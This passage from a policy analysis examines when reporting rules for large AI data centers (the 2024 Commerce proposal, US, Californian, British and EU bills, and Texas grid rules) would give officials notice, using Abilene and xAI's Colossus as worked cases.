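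In early March 2026 Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that the two companies had dropped the expansion after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, and that Meta was considering the lease. Oracle objected to the coverage, saying in a statement quoted by Capacity that two buildings were operational and the rest of the campus was on track. Its statement concerned the original eight buildings. OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, Sachin Katti, confirmed that OpenAI had considered a further expansion and chosen to put the capacity elsewhere. On March 27 Crusoe named Microsoft as the customer for two new buildings and a 900-megawatt on-site power plant.

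An entry filed when land clearing began would have listed the wrong chip owner and user for up to 145 days. One filed with the state's December registration would have been wrong for up to 100 days.

The type of chip was also undecided. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that Nvidia had paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the space and then approached Meta, to keep out chips from Nvidia's rival AMD. Crusoe had already cleared land and designed the buildings, but such a deposit would make sense only if it could not yet know whose chips they would hold.

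Epoch now projects that the two buildings will use Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, with the first operating in September 2027 and the second in November. It expects their 672 megawatts of computing equipment to provide 1.48 million H100-equivalents. An official using the ratio of chips to power in the first eight buildings would have predicted about 830,000, little more than half as many.

### One notice, one per building, or one that changes

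A single notice for the full plan would have worked fairly well for the first eight buildings. If filed in March 2025, it would have correctly stated the number of buildings, the power and the chip about four months before the first building crossed the threshold at 8 bits. It would have given a completion date half a year too early and left out the expansion. It would also have depended on Crusoe having one plan to report. In July 2024 Crusoe had committed to 200 megawatts and hoped for more, so it could honestly have registered either size.

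Texas received a separate notice for each building, and the resulting entries can conflict. Building 6 has two. The department's entry for construction gives a completion date of December 21, 2026, while the entry for the interior, filed four weeks later, gives May 26, 2026, which puts the inside of the building seven months ahead of the outside. Each entry also stands alone, so an official would have to add up the campus by hand from entries listed under code names. Separate notices work at Abilene only because every building exceeds the threshold. On the invented four-hall campus, no single hall does, so none would need a notice.

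An entry that the companies must amend avoids both problems, as long as the rule says which changes count. At Abilene, the changes worth reporting would have been the halved chip count, Microsoft's departure from the leasing chain, the delay from mid-2026 to the end of the year, and the new tenant for the expansion. None of them coincides with a construction milestone or a permit, so companies required to update only at those points would have reported them late. It is also unclear whose entry should be amended for the ninth building, which the state numbers with the other eight but Crusoe describes as part of a new campus next door. If the chip owner were responsible for the entry, Microsoft would open a second one and neither would show the 2.1-gigawatt total. Making the developer responsible would put the original eight buildings and the expansion in one entry.

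Regular updates would probably have given more accurate dates than any single early notice. In June 2026 Oracle gave no dates for the rest of Abilene beyond "subsequent quarters," but it predicted that total deliveries across all its sites would approach 1 gigawatt in the quarter then under way. In September it reported 850 megawatts, at most 15 percent below its prediction. The dates that the state entries gave a year ahead for buildings 7 and 8 were off by more than four months.

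## The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal: quarterly notice of plans six months ahead

The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which never took effect, would have required companies to report large AI clusters every quarter, including any they planned for the next six months. With fixed filing dates, regulators can learn of changes of plan that occur between construction milestones, as the changes at Abilene did.

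### What the 2023 order required

The executive order of October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" a potential large-scale computing cluster. The reports had to give each cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

The verbs "acquire," "develop" and "possess" imply different dates. A company might acquire a cluster when it buys the chips, and might develop one from groundbreaking or even from the design stage. It possesses a cluster only once the machines are in place, and continues to possess it afterwards, so "possess" also covers clusters finished before the order.

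The order set no filing date for cluster reports and didn't require notice of plans. A neighboring clause, on companies that train powerful models, covers firms "demonstrating an intent" to develop one and requires information on "ongoing or planned activities." The cluster clause has no similar words, so an owner could reasonably have waited to report a cluster until it was built. The word "potential" in that clause makes this reading slightly less certain, since a potential cluster could be one that nobody has built yet.

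The order gave the Secretary 90 days to start collecting information. On January 26, 2024, two days before that deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which mostly handles export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning powerful models. The September 11 proposal would have replaced this one-time survey with a regular reporting requirement.

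The bureau added plans for the next six months to the cluster wording and replaced "possess" with "coming into possession," which describes an event instead of a continuing state. A company that had finished its cluster before the rule took effect, and planned nothing more, could therefore have argued that it had nothing to report. xAI would have been in a good position to argue this, because Musk announced the full 100,000 chips at Colossus nine days before the proposal appeared. The notice's introduction weakens the argument, since it counts companies that "have developed" large clusters among those that must file.

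### The filing calendar

The proposed text in the Federal Register would require a company to email the bureau on four dates a year and identify every covered activity planned for the next six months.

| Filing date | Covers plans up to |
|---|---|
| January 15 | July 15 |
| April 15 | October 15 |
| July 15 | January 15 |
| October 15 | April 15 |

The bureau would reply to the company's email with questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them. It would have 14 days to resubmit an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify an answer if the bureau asked, with extensions on request. The proposal set no deadline for the bureau to send its questions.

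The proposal lists four topics the questions had to cover, all about AI models, such as who holds a model and how it performed in safety tests. Location and computing power aren't on the list, although the order required both. The bureau could have added them, but the first email might have disclosed little more than that a company was planning a cluster, and an official might have waited another month or longer to learn where.

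After filing once, a company with no covered activity in a later quarter would have had to send an email affirming that. After seven such affirmations in a row, it could have stopped until it had something new to report. A company whose only notice was on April 15, 2025 would have sent its last affirmation on January 15, 2027. The bureau would have had no power to refuse a cluster.

The introduction and the binding text give slightly different six-month windows for planned activity. The introduction describes reports on the past quarter and on the six months "following the quarter," which for the April filing would end on September 30. The binding text counts from the notification and gives the example of April 15 to October 15, so this window is probably the one intended. But if a company took the past quarter from the introduction and the future window from the binding text, its reports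 would each omit the first two weeks of the current quarter. The October report, for example, would omit a cluster that came into use on October 5, because it would cover the quarter that ended in September and plans starting on October 15.

### How much notice the calendar gives

Suppose a company plans a cluster well ahead, and assume that the covered activity takes place on the day the cluster crosses the threshold of 10^20 op/s. The company must report on the earliest filing date whose window includes that day. If the cluster is due on October 15, the company must report it in the April 15 filing, 183 days ahead. If it is due on October 16, the company can wait until July 15, 93 days ahead. Over a year, the notice ranges from 91 to 184 days, and planning further ahead does not increase it.

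The six-month window hardly matters for a fast project. The notice is the length of the project minus the wait between the decision and the next filing date, which is at most 92 days. If a company decided on a 122-day project on July 15, just after sending its email, it would report the project on October 15, 30 days before finishing.

The table applies this to the build times that xAI and SpaceX have published: 64 days for the second cluster at Colossus 2, 92 days to double Colossus 1 and 122 days for its first phase. The last column assumes that the bureau sends its questions on the filing date and the company takes its full 30 days to answer.

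| Days from decision to threshold | Shortest notice | Longest notice | Time left when the answers arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28 days late | 64 days | 58 days late to 34 days |
| 92 | 0 days | 92 days | 30 days late to 62 days |
| 122 | 30 days | 122 days | 0 to 92 days |
| 184 or more | 91 days | 184 days | 61 to 154 days |

If companies made their decisions evenly through the year, the average wait would be about 46 days, so the Commerce Department would get an average of about 76 days' notice of a 122-day project. For a 64-day project, it would get no advance notice about 30 percent of the time.

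These figures are probably too pessimistic about real projects, because the published construction times seem to cover only the fitting-out, and a firm decides to build well before then. Few phases of this size can go from idea to operation in 64 days.

Extending the proposal's look-ahead from six months to a year would give nine to twelve months' notice of slow projects but no extra notice of a 122-day project. Monthly filing would raise the minimum notice of the 122-day project from 30 days to 91, because the wait until the next filing could never exceed 31 days.

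### The calendar applied to Memphis and Abilene

The next table shows how the proposal would have applied had it been in force throughout, with computing speed measured at 8-bit precision. The ranges again reflect the uncertain crossing dates. The last column counts from the first visible work at each site, which was the road at Colossus 1 and land clearing at the other two.

| Cluster | Assumption | First filing | Notice in days | Days from first site work |
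|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | xAI had a plan by mid-April 2024 | Apr 15, 2024 | 118–140 | 109–131 |
| Colossus 1 | The plan dates from May 3, 2024 | Jul 15, 2024 | 27–49 | 109–131 |
| Colossus 2 | xAI expected to cross by October 15, 2025 | Apr 15, 2025 | 146–183 | 192–229 |
| Colossus 2 | xAI expected to cross on October 16–19, 2025 | Jul 15, 2025 | 93–96 | 230–233 |
| Abilene, building 1 | The crossing date matched the plan | Apr 15, 2025 | 94–111 | 413–430 |

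For Abilene, the quarterly filing schedule would have given about a fourth of the notice that land clearing would have given. The January 2025 filing would have narrowly excluded building 1, because its window closed on July 15 and the earliest estimate for crossing the threshold is July 18. For Colossus 1, the schedule could have given slightly more notice than the road work did. It wouldn't matter that xAI moved into an existing factory, because the duty to file depends on what the company plans to run, not on whether it breaks ground.

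The rows for Colossus 2 show a weakness in fixed windows. A company that expected to cross the threshold in mid-October could delay its first notice by three months by moving its forecast a day or two. Nobody could easily prove the change was deliberate, because construction forecasts do move by a few days.

### When a plan counts

The two rows for Colossus 1 are 91 days apart, and the difference depends only on when xAI began to plan. xAI had been talking to Memphis officials since early March 2024, six weeks before the April filing date. If those talks amounted to a plan, xAI would have had to notify the bureau in April. But it could have argued that it was still comparing sites and had settled nothing until the start date implied by Musk's figure of 122 days.

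The proposal doesn't specify what counts as a plan. The binding text covers a company that "plans, within six months, to engage in" the activity, and the introduction refers to "having the intent to develop" a cluster within six months, but the definitions explain neither "plans" nor "intent." They do include "knowledge," borrowed from the export-control regulations, where it includes awareness that something is highly likely to happen, but the reporting duty never uses the word. If the duty had covered clusters that a company knew it would probably be running within six months, xAI would have found it harder to call its April talks exploratory.

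A lawmaker could also tie the plan to a document, by treating a company as having a plan once it signs a lease, orders the chips or asks a utility for power, whichever comes first. It is much easier for an inspector to check the date on a contract than to find out what executives intended.

The six-month limit already excludes ambitions without a near date. When xAI announced in December 2024 that it would expand to more than a million GPUs, it would have had to notify the bureau the next month under the proposal only if it expected to cross the threshold again by July 15. By the time a cluster is six months away, its owner has usually committed money to it, so it is harder to call the project only an idea.

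The calculations above count the six months back from the date the cluster crosses the threshold. But the proposal also covers *developing* a cluster, which could mean building one, and the six months would then count back from the start of construction. At Abilene, where land clearing began on May 31, 2024, the first report would have been due in January 2024, at least 550 days before building 1 crossed the threshold instead of 94 to 111. The later date fits the proposal better, because the proposal describes a cluster as connected machines with a certain speed, and a site being cleared has no machines yet. A company would presumably choose that reading too.

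### Enlarging a reported cluster

It's unclear whether adding chips to an already reported cluster counts as a new activity. The binding text covers acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster above the threshold, so a company that already has one can argue that it is only making the cluster bigger.

On the narrow reading, xAI would have reported the first cluster at Colossus 2 in April or July 2025 and then affirmed each quarter that it had no covered activity. The site grew from the equivalent of 278,000 H100s in October 2025 to 1.1 million in June 2026. The affirmations would have been defensible on that reading, but the bureau's records would have understated the site's computing capacity by a factor of four.

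If adding chips counts as developing the cluster, the quarterly schedule works well. The October 15, 2025 filing would have given 173 days' notice of the step that Epoch AI dates to April 6, 2026, and the January 15 filing would have given 151 days' notice of the June 15 step, provided that xAI had settled its plans by then. Both notice periods are longer than SpaceX says it needed to fit out either cluster.

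The proposal's introduction supports the wider reading. Under it, a company could stop filing only after seven reports affirming "no additions, updates, or changes" since the last one, and chips added to a reported cluster are plainly an addition. The binding text instead requires the company to affirm "no applicable activities." A company under investigation would rely on the binding text, so the bureau would have needed to move the introduction's words into it. The bureau would also have needed to set a minimum size for an addition, or companies would have had to report every replacement rack.

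### Delays and cancellations

The proposal has no provision for delayed plans. Suppose a company reports on April 15 that a cluster is due on October 1, but by July expects it the following March 1. The July filing covers plans only up to January 15, so it no longer includes the cluster. If the company has nothing else planned, it affirms that it has no covered activity. The cluster returns in the October filing, but for the three months before that, the bureau can't tell whether the company has delayed the project or dropped it.

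The correction procedure wouldn't help because it applies to filings that were "incomplete when filed," and the April notice was complete and accurate when the company sent it. The bureau could try to ask a clarifying question about the company's earlier answers, but it would have to notice the problem first.

A company files the same affirmation whether a project is cancelled or delayed. The introduction's "updates, or changes" would cover both if it were binding. Adding a line to the quarterly email that states whether each previously reported project is on time, late or dropped would solve most of this problem with little extra work.

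The six-month look-ahead keeps many cancelled plans out of the bureau's records. Epoch AI expects the first building of the Abilene expansion to operate in September 2027. If the six months were counted back from the start of operation, nobody would have to report the building until April 15, 2027. Microsoft replaced Oracle and OpenAI more than a year before that date, so the bureau would have had no entry to correct.

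### Burden and public comments

The bureau asked for comments on how often companies should file, and on other ways to get the information in time. It justified quarterly filing as a compromise between getting timely information and giving companies a schedule they could plan around.

The department estimated that the total burden would be 5,000 hours a year across all respondents, and that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds at the time. That is about 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies, or 83 hours per quarterly filing, and 1,000 hours a year each if there were only five. The estimate covers AI models as well as clusters, and most of the time would probably go to answering questions about model safety and security. Reporting the dates would take little time, since a company that builds a cluster this large already keeps a construction schedule.

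Secrecy may be a more serious drawback of early reporting. A finished data center is easy to notice, but a company's plans for the next six months can reveal its strategy to competitors. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive," asked for advice on how to store it, and said it would treat the reports as confidential under the Defense Production Act, the law that lets the government survey defense-related industries. The list of reported plans would therefore have been closed to the public, including the residents and council members who learned of Colossus from the news.

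The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, 30 days after publication. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds on behalf of a think tank, the Center for Data Innovation. That objection concerns who should have to file, not when. Agencies normally answer comments when they issue the final rule, and the bureau has not issued one.

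### After the order was revoked

In December 2024 the proposal looked close to completion. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) reported that the department's regulatory agenda, a twice-yearly list of rules in progress, placed the proposal at the final rule stage. The revocation came three weeks later. Another order, issued on January 23, 2025 and reproduced by CustomsMobile, directed three White House advisers to immediately review all actions taken under the revoked order.

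The proposal remained pending anyway. The spring 2025 agenda still listed it at the final rule stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (September 2025). The proposal is also missing from the Commerce Department's entries in the *Regulatory Reform Report*, a federal list of actions that agencies completed in fiscal year 2025.

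The proposal's status in 2026 is uncertain. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a law firm's summary of the department's 2026 agenda, doesn't list it among the pending, completed or withdrawn rules. But the summary covers rules that affect international trade, so it could omit a domestic reporting duty for that reason alone.

A place on the agenda wouldn't mean much in any case, because the department can be slow to formally rescind rules it has abandoned. It announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era rule on chip exports, but didn't formally do so until November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Reviving the reporting proposal would take much more than a formal step. The revocation didn't change the Defense Production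 Act, which the bureau relied on along with the order, but no one in the current administration has a presidential instruction to finish the rule.

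## Data-center reporting bills in the United States, Britain and the European Union

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal stalled, but lawmakers elsewhere kept writing reporting rules for data centers. None of those rules sets a threshold in computing power, although operators must report their servers' computing capacity under the EU's. The American rules mostly respond to worries about electricity bills and water, the EU's concerns energy efficiency, and the British government is worried about outages. The UK Government's *Data centres* factsheet cites a heatwave in July 2022, when two data centers failed and knocked out most clinical IT systems at three hospitals. The rules also differ on when the duty to report begins. Some apply as soon as a company wants to build, while under others an authority could first learn of a hall more than a year after it opened.

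### Status in December 2026

None of the American federal bills is law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

On March 25, 2026, Senator Dick Durbin introduced S. 4213, the *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Senate sent both bills to committee the same day. Senator Ed Markey has published a U.S. Senate discussion draft that leaves its name and number blank. Representative Eugene Vindman introduced H.R. 10950 in the House on October 29, according to *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026).

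Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced H.R. 9183, the House bill on yearly environmental reports, which has been with two committees since June. Senator Markey sponsors the Senate version. Broadband Breakfast describes mandatory reporting as an active issue for one of the two House committees, Energy and Commerce, once Democrats take over the House in January.

Two related bills advanced further in Congress, though neither would require companies to report. The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which addresses who pays for grid upgrades, 417 to 3 in September, but Senate Democrats then blocked it. The House science committee approved H.R. 9372, which would standardize how the federal government studies data centers' energy and water use, 34 to 1 in June (Davidson, 2026, *House committee advances data center study bill*).

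California has moved faster. On September 21, 2026, it enacted AB 1577, on energy reporting (GovBuddy, *AB 1577*, 2026), and AB 2469, on water (CalMatters, *AB 2469*, 2026).

In Britain, the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on November 24, and the Lords return to it on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). After the bill becomes law, ministers must still make further rules before the data-center duties apply. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report since 2024.

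| Text | What starts the duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Markey's draft | Certificate needed "before proposed construction activities may begin" | Before building |
| California AB 2469 | Permit for construction or expansion | Before building |
| H.R. 9183 | Yearly report above 50 MW | While running |
| British bill | Three months from designation | While running |
| EU rule | Yearly report from 500 kW | While running |
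| Durbin's S. 4213 | "Seeking to construct" or "seeking to expand," then yearly | Both |
| Vindman's H.R. 10950 | Covers existing and proposed centers | Both |
| Sanders's S. 4214 | Building or upgrading may not "commence or proceed" | Both |
| California AB 1577 | Permit application, then energization, then yearly | Both |

Sanders's bill would impose a ban rather than a reporting duty, stopping new projects and work already under way until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the effects of data centers. The Secretary of Energy would report to Congress every quarter on each AI data center and could use subpoenas and inspections to get the facts. Senator Josh Hawley's bill, the U.S. Senate's *GRID Act* (2026), also covers both stages. Under it, a company could not "build, own, operate, or maintain" a data center that draws on the public grid, though existing sites would have separate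 terms.

### "Seeking to construct"

Durbin's bill would require a report from "each person seeking to construct" a data center with a projected use of at least 25 megawatts, and from any operator "seeking to expand" one. They would send the state a forecast of energy and water use for the first five years of operation. If the state had no program to collect the reports, the reports would go to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Secretaries of Energy and Agriculture.

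The phrase "seeking to construct" could apply very early, such as when a company tours sites, buys an option on land or applies for its first permit. At Colossus 1, where the whole build took about four months, xAI first talked with officials about seven weeks before it began site work.

It could also apply very late, because the bill sets no due date for the first report on a new or expanded center, though yearly reports must begin within a year of enactment. The wording implies only that the first report comes before opening, since it concerns a center that "would operate" in the state. A developer could file a week before the first hall opened and argue that it had complied.

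The penalty is hard to apply without a due date, because the federal agencies would fine an operator $20,000 for each day of violation and nobody could say which day was the first. A full year of fines would come to $7.3 million, less than 1 percent of the roughly $950 million that a 25-megawatt center costs at Epoch AI's rate.

Anyone seeking to construct a data center must report, but the federal fine applies only to a "data center operator," a term the bill takes from a 2007 energy law. A developer still choosing a site could argue that it isn't an operator yet. The expansion clause also covers only operators. Crusoe, which cleared land for the Abilene expansion next to halls full of Oracle's chips, might not have counted as one. It might still have had to report as a person seeking to construct a new center, but the bill is unclear on this point.

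States could fix much of this, because the bill lets them make their own regulations. A state could require the report with the first permit application or before any site work, whichever came earlier. The 2024 federal proposal was vague about what counted as a plan, but it did set filing dates.

The word "proposed" in Vindman's bill raises a similar problem, because it could describe a project at any point from a press release to a signed building contract. The bill's penalties are much heavier, at up to $1 million a day for missing, incomplete or misleading reports. Companies would also have to disclose whether a facility's owners had signed non-disclosure agreements with public officials. Officials at the Memphis utility signed such agreements over Colossus, and an early filing under this bill could have revealed them.

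### Permits and certificates

A reporting rule triggered by a permit application is easier to enforce than one triggered by an intention to build, because the application is dated. Markey's draft is the strictest version of this approach. The owner of a planned center above 50 megawatts would need a certificate from the Federal Communications Commission that the construction would not harm the public interest, and the commission could refuse. The draft sets no deadline for a decision, so how much notice officials got would depend partly on how long they took to decide. It also doesn't define "construction activities," so it is unclear whether refitting a factory, as xAI did in Memphis, would count.

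California's AB 1577 adds a simpler duty to the existing local permit process. The owner or operator must give the city or county its best estimates of the center's yearly energy use, on-site generation and noise "upon applying" for a discretionary permit or land-use approval. It must also file with the state's Energy Commission "upon energization," giving the site's address, its floor area and the peak capacity stated in its request for a grid connection. Yearly reports follow. Data centers below 10 megawatts are exempt.

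If the Abilene site had been in California, and Crusoe had needed a discretionary approval before clearing the land, the first filing would have come more than 413 days before building 1 crossed the yardstick. The second would have come roughly five to seven weeks before, assuming the building got power at about the time the first racks arrived. Those dates suit a register quite well, but the filings go to different offices. The city would receive the first and the state the second, and AB 1577 doesn't require the city to pass its estimates on.

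The word "discretionary" also leaves a gap. Officials decide discretionary permits case by case, but they must grant a "ministerial" permit to any applicant who meets the written standards. A company moving into a warehouse already zoned for its use might need only a ministerial permit, and its first report would then come at energization.

Under AB 2469, a city or county may not approve either kind of permit for a new data center until the applicant has supplied a water supply assessment, projected water use and details of the planned workforce. The rule needs no due date or separate fine, since an applicant who is slow to disclose has to wait for the permit.

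A reporting rule tied to the wrong permit can still bring notice too late. Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026), which collects bills as they stood in mid-March, includes California's AB 2619. That bill would have required a water estimate before a data center applied for its first business license. Companies generally need that license to operate, not to build, so the estimate could have arrived after the building was up.

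The industry has objected to such rules more over fairness than timing. Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told LAist that reporting tied to a license or permit should also apply to similar commercial and industrial water users. That objection is reasonable for water but much weaker for a register of AI chips, because other large water users rarely have AI chips.

### Yearly reports and the British three months

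The EU rule requires a report by May 15 on the previous calendar year. A hall that opened on December 31, 2025 would first have appeared in a report 135 days later, and one that opened on January 1, 2025 would have appeared 499 days later. Under the same rule, a report due on May 15, 2026 would have shown Colossus 2 with only its first cluster. By then the site had twice the capacity of that cluster, and a month later it had four times as much.

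H.R. 9183 could be even slower. Operators would report to the EPA once a year. If a report was late, the agency would first ask the operator to correct the problem, and it could impose a penalty only if the report was still missing six months after the due date. A center that opened just after one due date could run for about 18 months before its owner faced a penalty. SpaceX took less than 16 months to go from first clearing land at Colossus 2 to having the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s there.

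The British bill has a shorter delay. It would cover data centers with at least 1 megawatt of rated IT load, meaning the power supplied to installed IT equipment in normal operation, or 10 megawatts if the owner runs the center solely for its own needs. An operator that meets the threshold would count as designated and would then have three months to notify Ofcom, the communications regulator. For Colossus 1, the three months would have begun between June 12 and August 11, 2024, and ended 10 to 70 days after Musk announced the full cluster. The bill would give an operator only 24 hours to report a serious cyber incident. This difference in urgency makes sense for a regulator concerned with outages, because a half-filled hall with few customers isn't yet much of a risk.

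British officials would probably learn of the biggest projects sooner through other channels. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), describes five AI Growth Zones, areas able to host sites above 500 megawatts, where data centers get faster grid connections and cheaper energy. A voluntary covenant published in October 2026 offers similar help to "strategic" projects that meet its tests. Developers who want these benefits have to come forward early, but those who don't need them can leave their projects undeclared. Britain has only about 2 gigawatts of data-center capacity, so missing even one site above 500 megawatts would be a large omission.

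### Enlarging a campus in 20-megawatt steps

A per-project threshold applies to each project separately, so an owner can stay under it by building in small pieces. Suppose one company builds ten connected halls of 20 megawatts each, one after another. At the ratio of chips to power in Abilene's first building, each hall would hold the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s, or 4.9 × 10^19 op/s at 8-bit precision. The third hall would take the campus past the yardstick.

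Colorado's SB 26-102, as Caltech recorded it in March, would cover a new data center with a peak load above 30 megawatts, or an existing one that adds more than 30. A 200-megawatt campus built as ten 20-megawatt halls would stay outside the law if each later hall counted as an addition, because no hall would exceed 30 megawatts. The bill also sets a collective threshold of 60 megawatts for several data centers. If the state treated the halls as separate new centers, the fourth would take the total above that threshold.

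| Text | First hall that brings the campus in | Treatment of expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-102 | None, or the fourth | Counts only above 30 MW added |
| Durbin's S. 4213 | Probably the second | Report from an operator "seeking to expand" |
| Sanders's S. 4214 | The second at the latest | Stops any "upgrading" |
| Markey's draft | The third | Not mentioned |
| H.R. 9183 | The third | Shows up in the next yearly report |
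| California AB 1577 | The first | New filing after a "substantive change" |
| California AB 2469 | The first | Counts if peak water use rises |
| British bill | The first | Notice of "significant changes" |
| EU rule | The first | Shows up in the next yearly report |

The entry for Durbin's bill depends on how one reads "projected energy use". An operator must report when it wants to enlarge a data center whose projected energy use is at least 25 megawatts. If that figure describes the enlarged center, the second hall qualifies, because it brings the total to 40. If it describes only the addition, no 20-megawatt step ever qualifies. Under that second reading, the owner would avoid the early notice but would still owe yearly reports once the campus's peak demand reached 25 megawatts, and each report must forecast at least the next five years. The gap is bigger if each hall counts as a separate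 data center, since nothing in the bill combines the energy use of neighboring buildings.

The other federal texts do group buildings together, some more carefully than others. Markey's draft groups facilities "with the same owner in the same utility area." A developer could get around that by giving each building its own holding company, and something similar already happens when investors finance buildings separately. The draft leaves it to the commission to write rules against this. Sanders's bill would count connected sites under common control as one center, so separate holding companies would not help. H.R. 9183 covers any "connected group" above 50 megawatts.

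A campus that is already covered can also grow without the regulator noticing. Markey's draft would require the commission to review each certificate at least every two years, but it does not make clear whether a new hall needs a new certificate. Colossus 2 quadrupled in eight months, so a campus could grow that much between reviews. According to the British factsheet, operators must give Ofcom their name, address, contact details and representatives, and report significant changes to that information. Size isn't on the list, although later rules could add it. Unless they do, an operator that grew from 2 megawatts to 500 would not have to report the change.

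AB 1577 handles growth better. Its filing at energization includes the peak capacity from the grid-connection request, so if the company had requested all 200 megawatts at the start, the state would know the full planned capacity when the first hall got power. Later halls would add floor area, which is also on the form, so they would probably count as a substantive change.

An early version of AB 2469 went further than any of these laws and bills. It would have let cities ask for a water use assessment covering a data center's phases of growth, the trigger points for additional demand, and its water use when fully built. Legislators first removed those three items, then dropped the whole assessment. The final law applies to each expansion separately, and only if it raises peak water use, so adding a hall with a closed cooling loop might not count.

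### Reading these rules as a register of computing power

Most of these texts measure only electricity or water, so they would miss some of the changes most important to record in a register of computing power. Newer chips can multiply a site's computing capacity with a much smaller increase in power, as Epoch AI's projections for Omaha show. A company could replace every chip in a hall without changing the floor area or its request for grid power, so AB 1577 would not require an update. Of the American and British texts, only Sanders's bill, which bans "upgrading," clearly covers new chips in an old hall. Under the EU rule, the swap should appear in the servers' reported capacity, but only in the next yearly report.

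A fixed number of megawatts also supports more computing power with each generation of chips. Twenty-five megawatts of computing equipment provides about 6.1 × 10^19 op/s at 8-bit precision with the chips in Abilene's first building, and about 1.1 × 10^20 with the Rubin chips that Epoch AI expects in the expansion next door. A hall kept just under Durbin's threshold could therefore be well below the yardstick in 2025 and slightly above it in 2027.

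Grid and water planners work years ahead, so they can use a rough forecast at the permit stage followed by yearly corrections. But an authority that wanted to inspect a hall before the racks went in would need a notice between the forecast and the first correction, when the owner orders the chips or schedules their delivery, and none of the texts requires one.

The bills also would not identify everyone a register needs. AB 1577 puts the duty on whoever oversees daily operations for the entire facility, regardless of who rents space or hosts equipment there. At Abilene, a report under that rule might have named Crusoe but not Oracle or OpenAI. Durbin's bill would let local governments see individual reports, but states could give federal agencies only anonymized and aggregated information, which the agencies could not use to build a list of sites. Some of the most sensitive facilities would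 be missing. California's bill exempts publicly owned centers and publicly funded national-security ones, and the British bill leaves out centers that the intelligence agencies run or that handle secret government data.

An authority could still use the early filings to prompt registration. A city that receives an AB 1577 estimate knows that someone plans a large data center, where it will be and roughly how much energy it will use. A register would only need to add questions about the chips and their owner. California's law allows for this, because its restrictions on what the state and cities may disclose about a data center's customers do not limit reporting duties under any other law.

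## Grid rules: disclosure when power is requested, registration when load is connected

A company planning a large data center has to approach a utility early, whatever reporting law applies, because a connection of this size can require new power lines. In Texas, a company that requests 75 megawatts or more has to disclose its plans and commit money to them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, also wants to register data centers, but its proposed criteria are based on load that is already connected. A large Texas campus could be subject to both requirements, since the federal duty to register with NERC applies in every state except Alaska and Hawaii.

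### What Texas asks for

Texas's *S.B. No. 6*, enacted in 2025, makes large customers contribute to the cost of connecting them to the grid and leaves the details to the Public Utility Commission of Texas. The House version of the bill set the threshold at 75 megawatts of total load at a single site and let the commission choose a lower figure.

The commission voted on March 12, 2026 to publish a draft rule. Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the steps below. A final rule could change the amounts.

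| Stage | What the customer would have to do |
|---|---|
| Before the grid study | Prove control of the site, disclose similar requests, give a schedule for drawing power, pay a study fee of $100,000 (or $300,000 above 250 MW), post security of $50,000 per MW |
| Within 30 days after the study | Sign a connection agreement or lose the request, pay a non-refundable $50,000 per MW, pay all direct connection costs |
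| As phases start on schedule | Receive 20 percent of the remaining security in steps |
| After five years at the contracted demand | Receive the rest |

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, conducts the grid study to check whether the grid can carry the new load.

The disclosure of similar requests is aimed at developers who ask several utilities for power but intend to build only once. Under the House version, a customer must state whether it is pursuing a "substantially similar request" in Texas whose approval would lead it to change, delay or withdraw the current one. The customer may leave out competitively sensitive details, and the utility may share the answer only with the commission and ERCOT. Without this disclosure, a register that began at the power request could list one campus in five places, each under a real company's name.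 The requirement covers only requests in Texas, so a developer also considering a site in Oklahoma would not have to mention it.

Site control means a deed, a purchase option or a lease, and a lease must run at least five years past the date when the customer has contracted to reach peak demand. Any of these would give a plan a date that an inspector can check, but an option is the weakest evidence because the developer can let it expire.

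The House version also defines the customer to include any "successor in interest," so the obligations would pass to a buyer if the developer sold the project. They would not necessarily apply to a tenant. At Abilene, for example, Lancium arranged the grid connection and could have made a disclosure without naming Oracle or OpenAI.

### Phases and expansions

The schedule for drawing power is the part of the Texas file most useful for a campus that opens in phases. The customer would list how many megawatts it will take and when, so a single filing could cover every hall. If the customer withdrew or missed a milestone by six months, the utility would first use the security to cover costs it could not otherwise recover. It would then return 20 percent of what was left and put the other 80 percent toward its grid investment.

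This probably makes the stated size more accurate, because every extra megawatt requires another $50,000. It helps less with dates, because the developer loses money if a phase is late but not if it is early, and so has a reason to file cautiously late dates. An official who relied on the schedule to inspect an empty hall might find the racks already there.

The draft would apply to an expansion that brings a site to 75 megawatts for the first time, or that adds at least 75 megawatts to a site already at that level. The bill would have allowed a stricter rule, because it covers any expanded connection that leaves the site's total load above the threshold.

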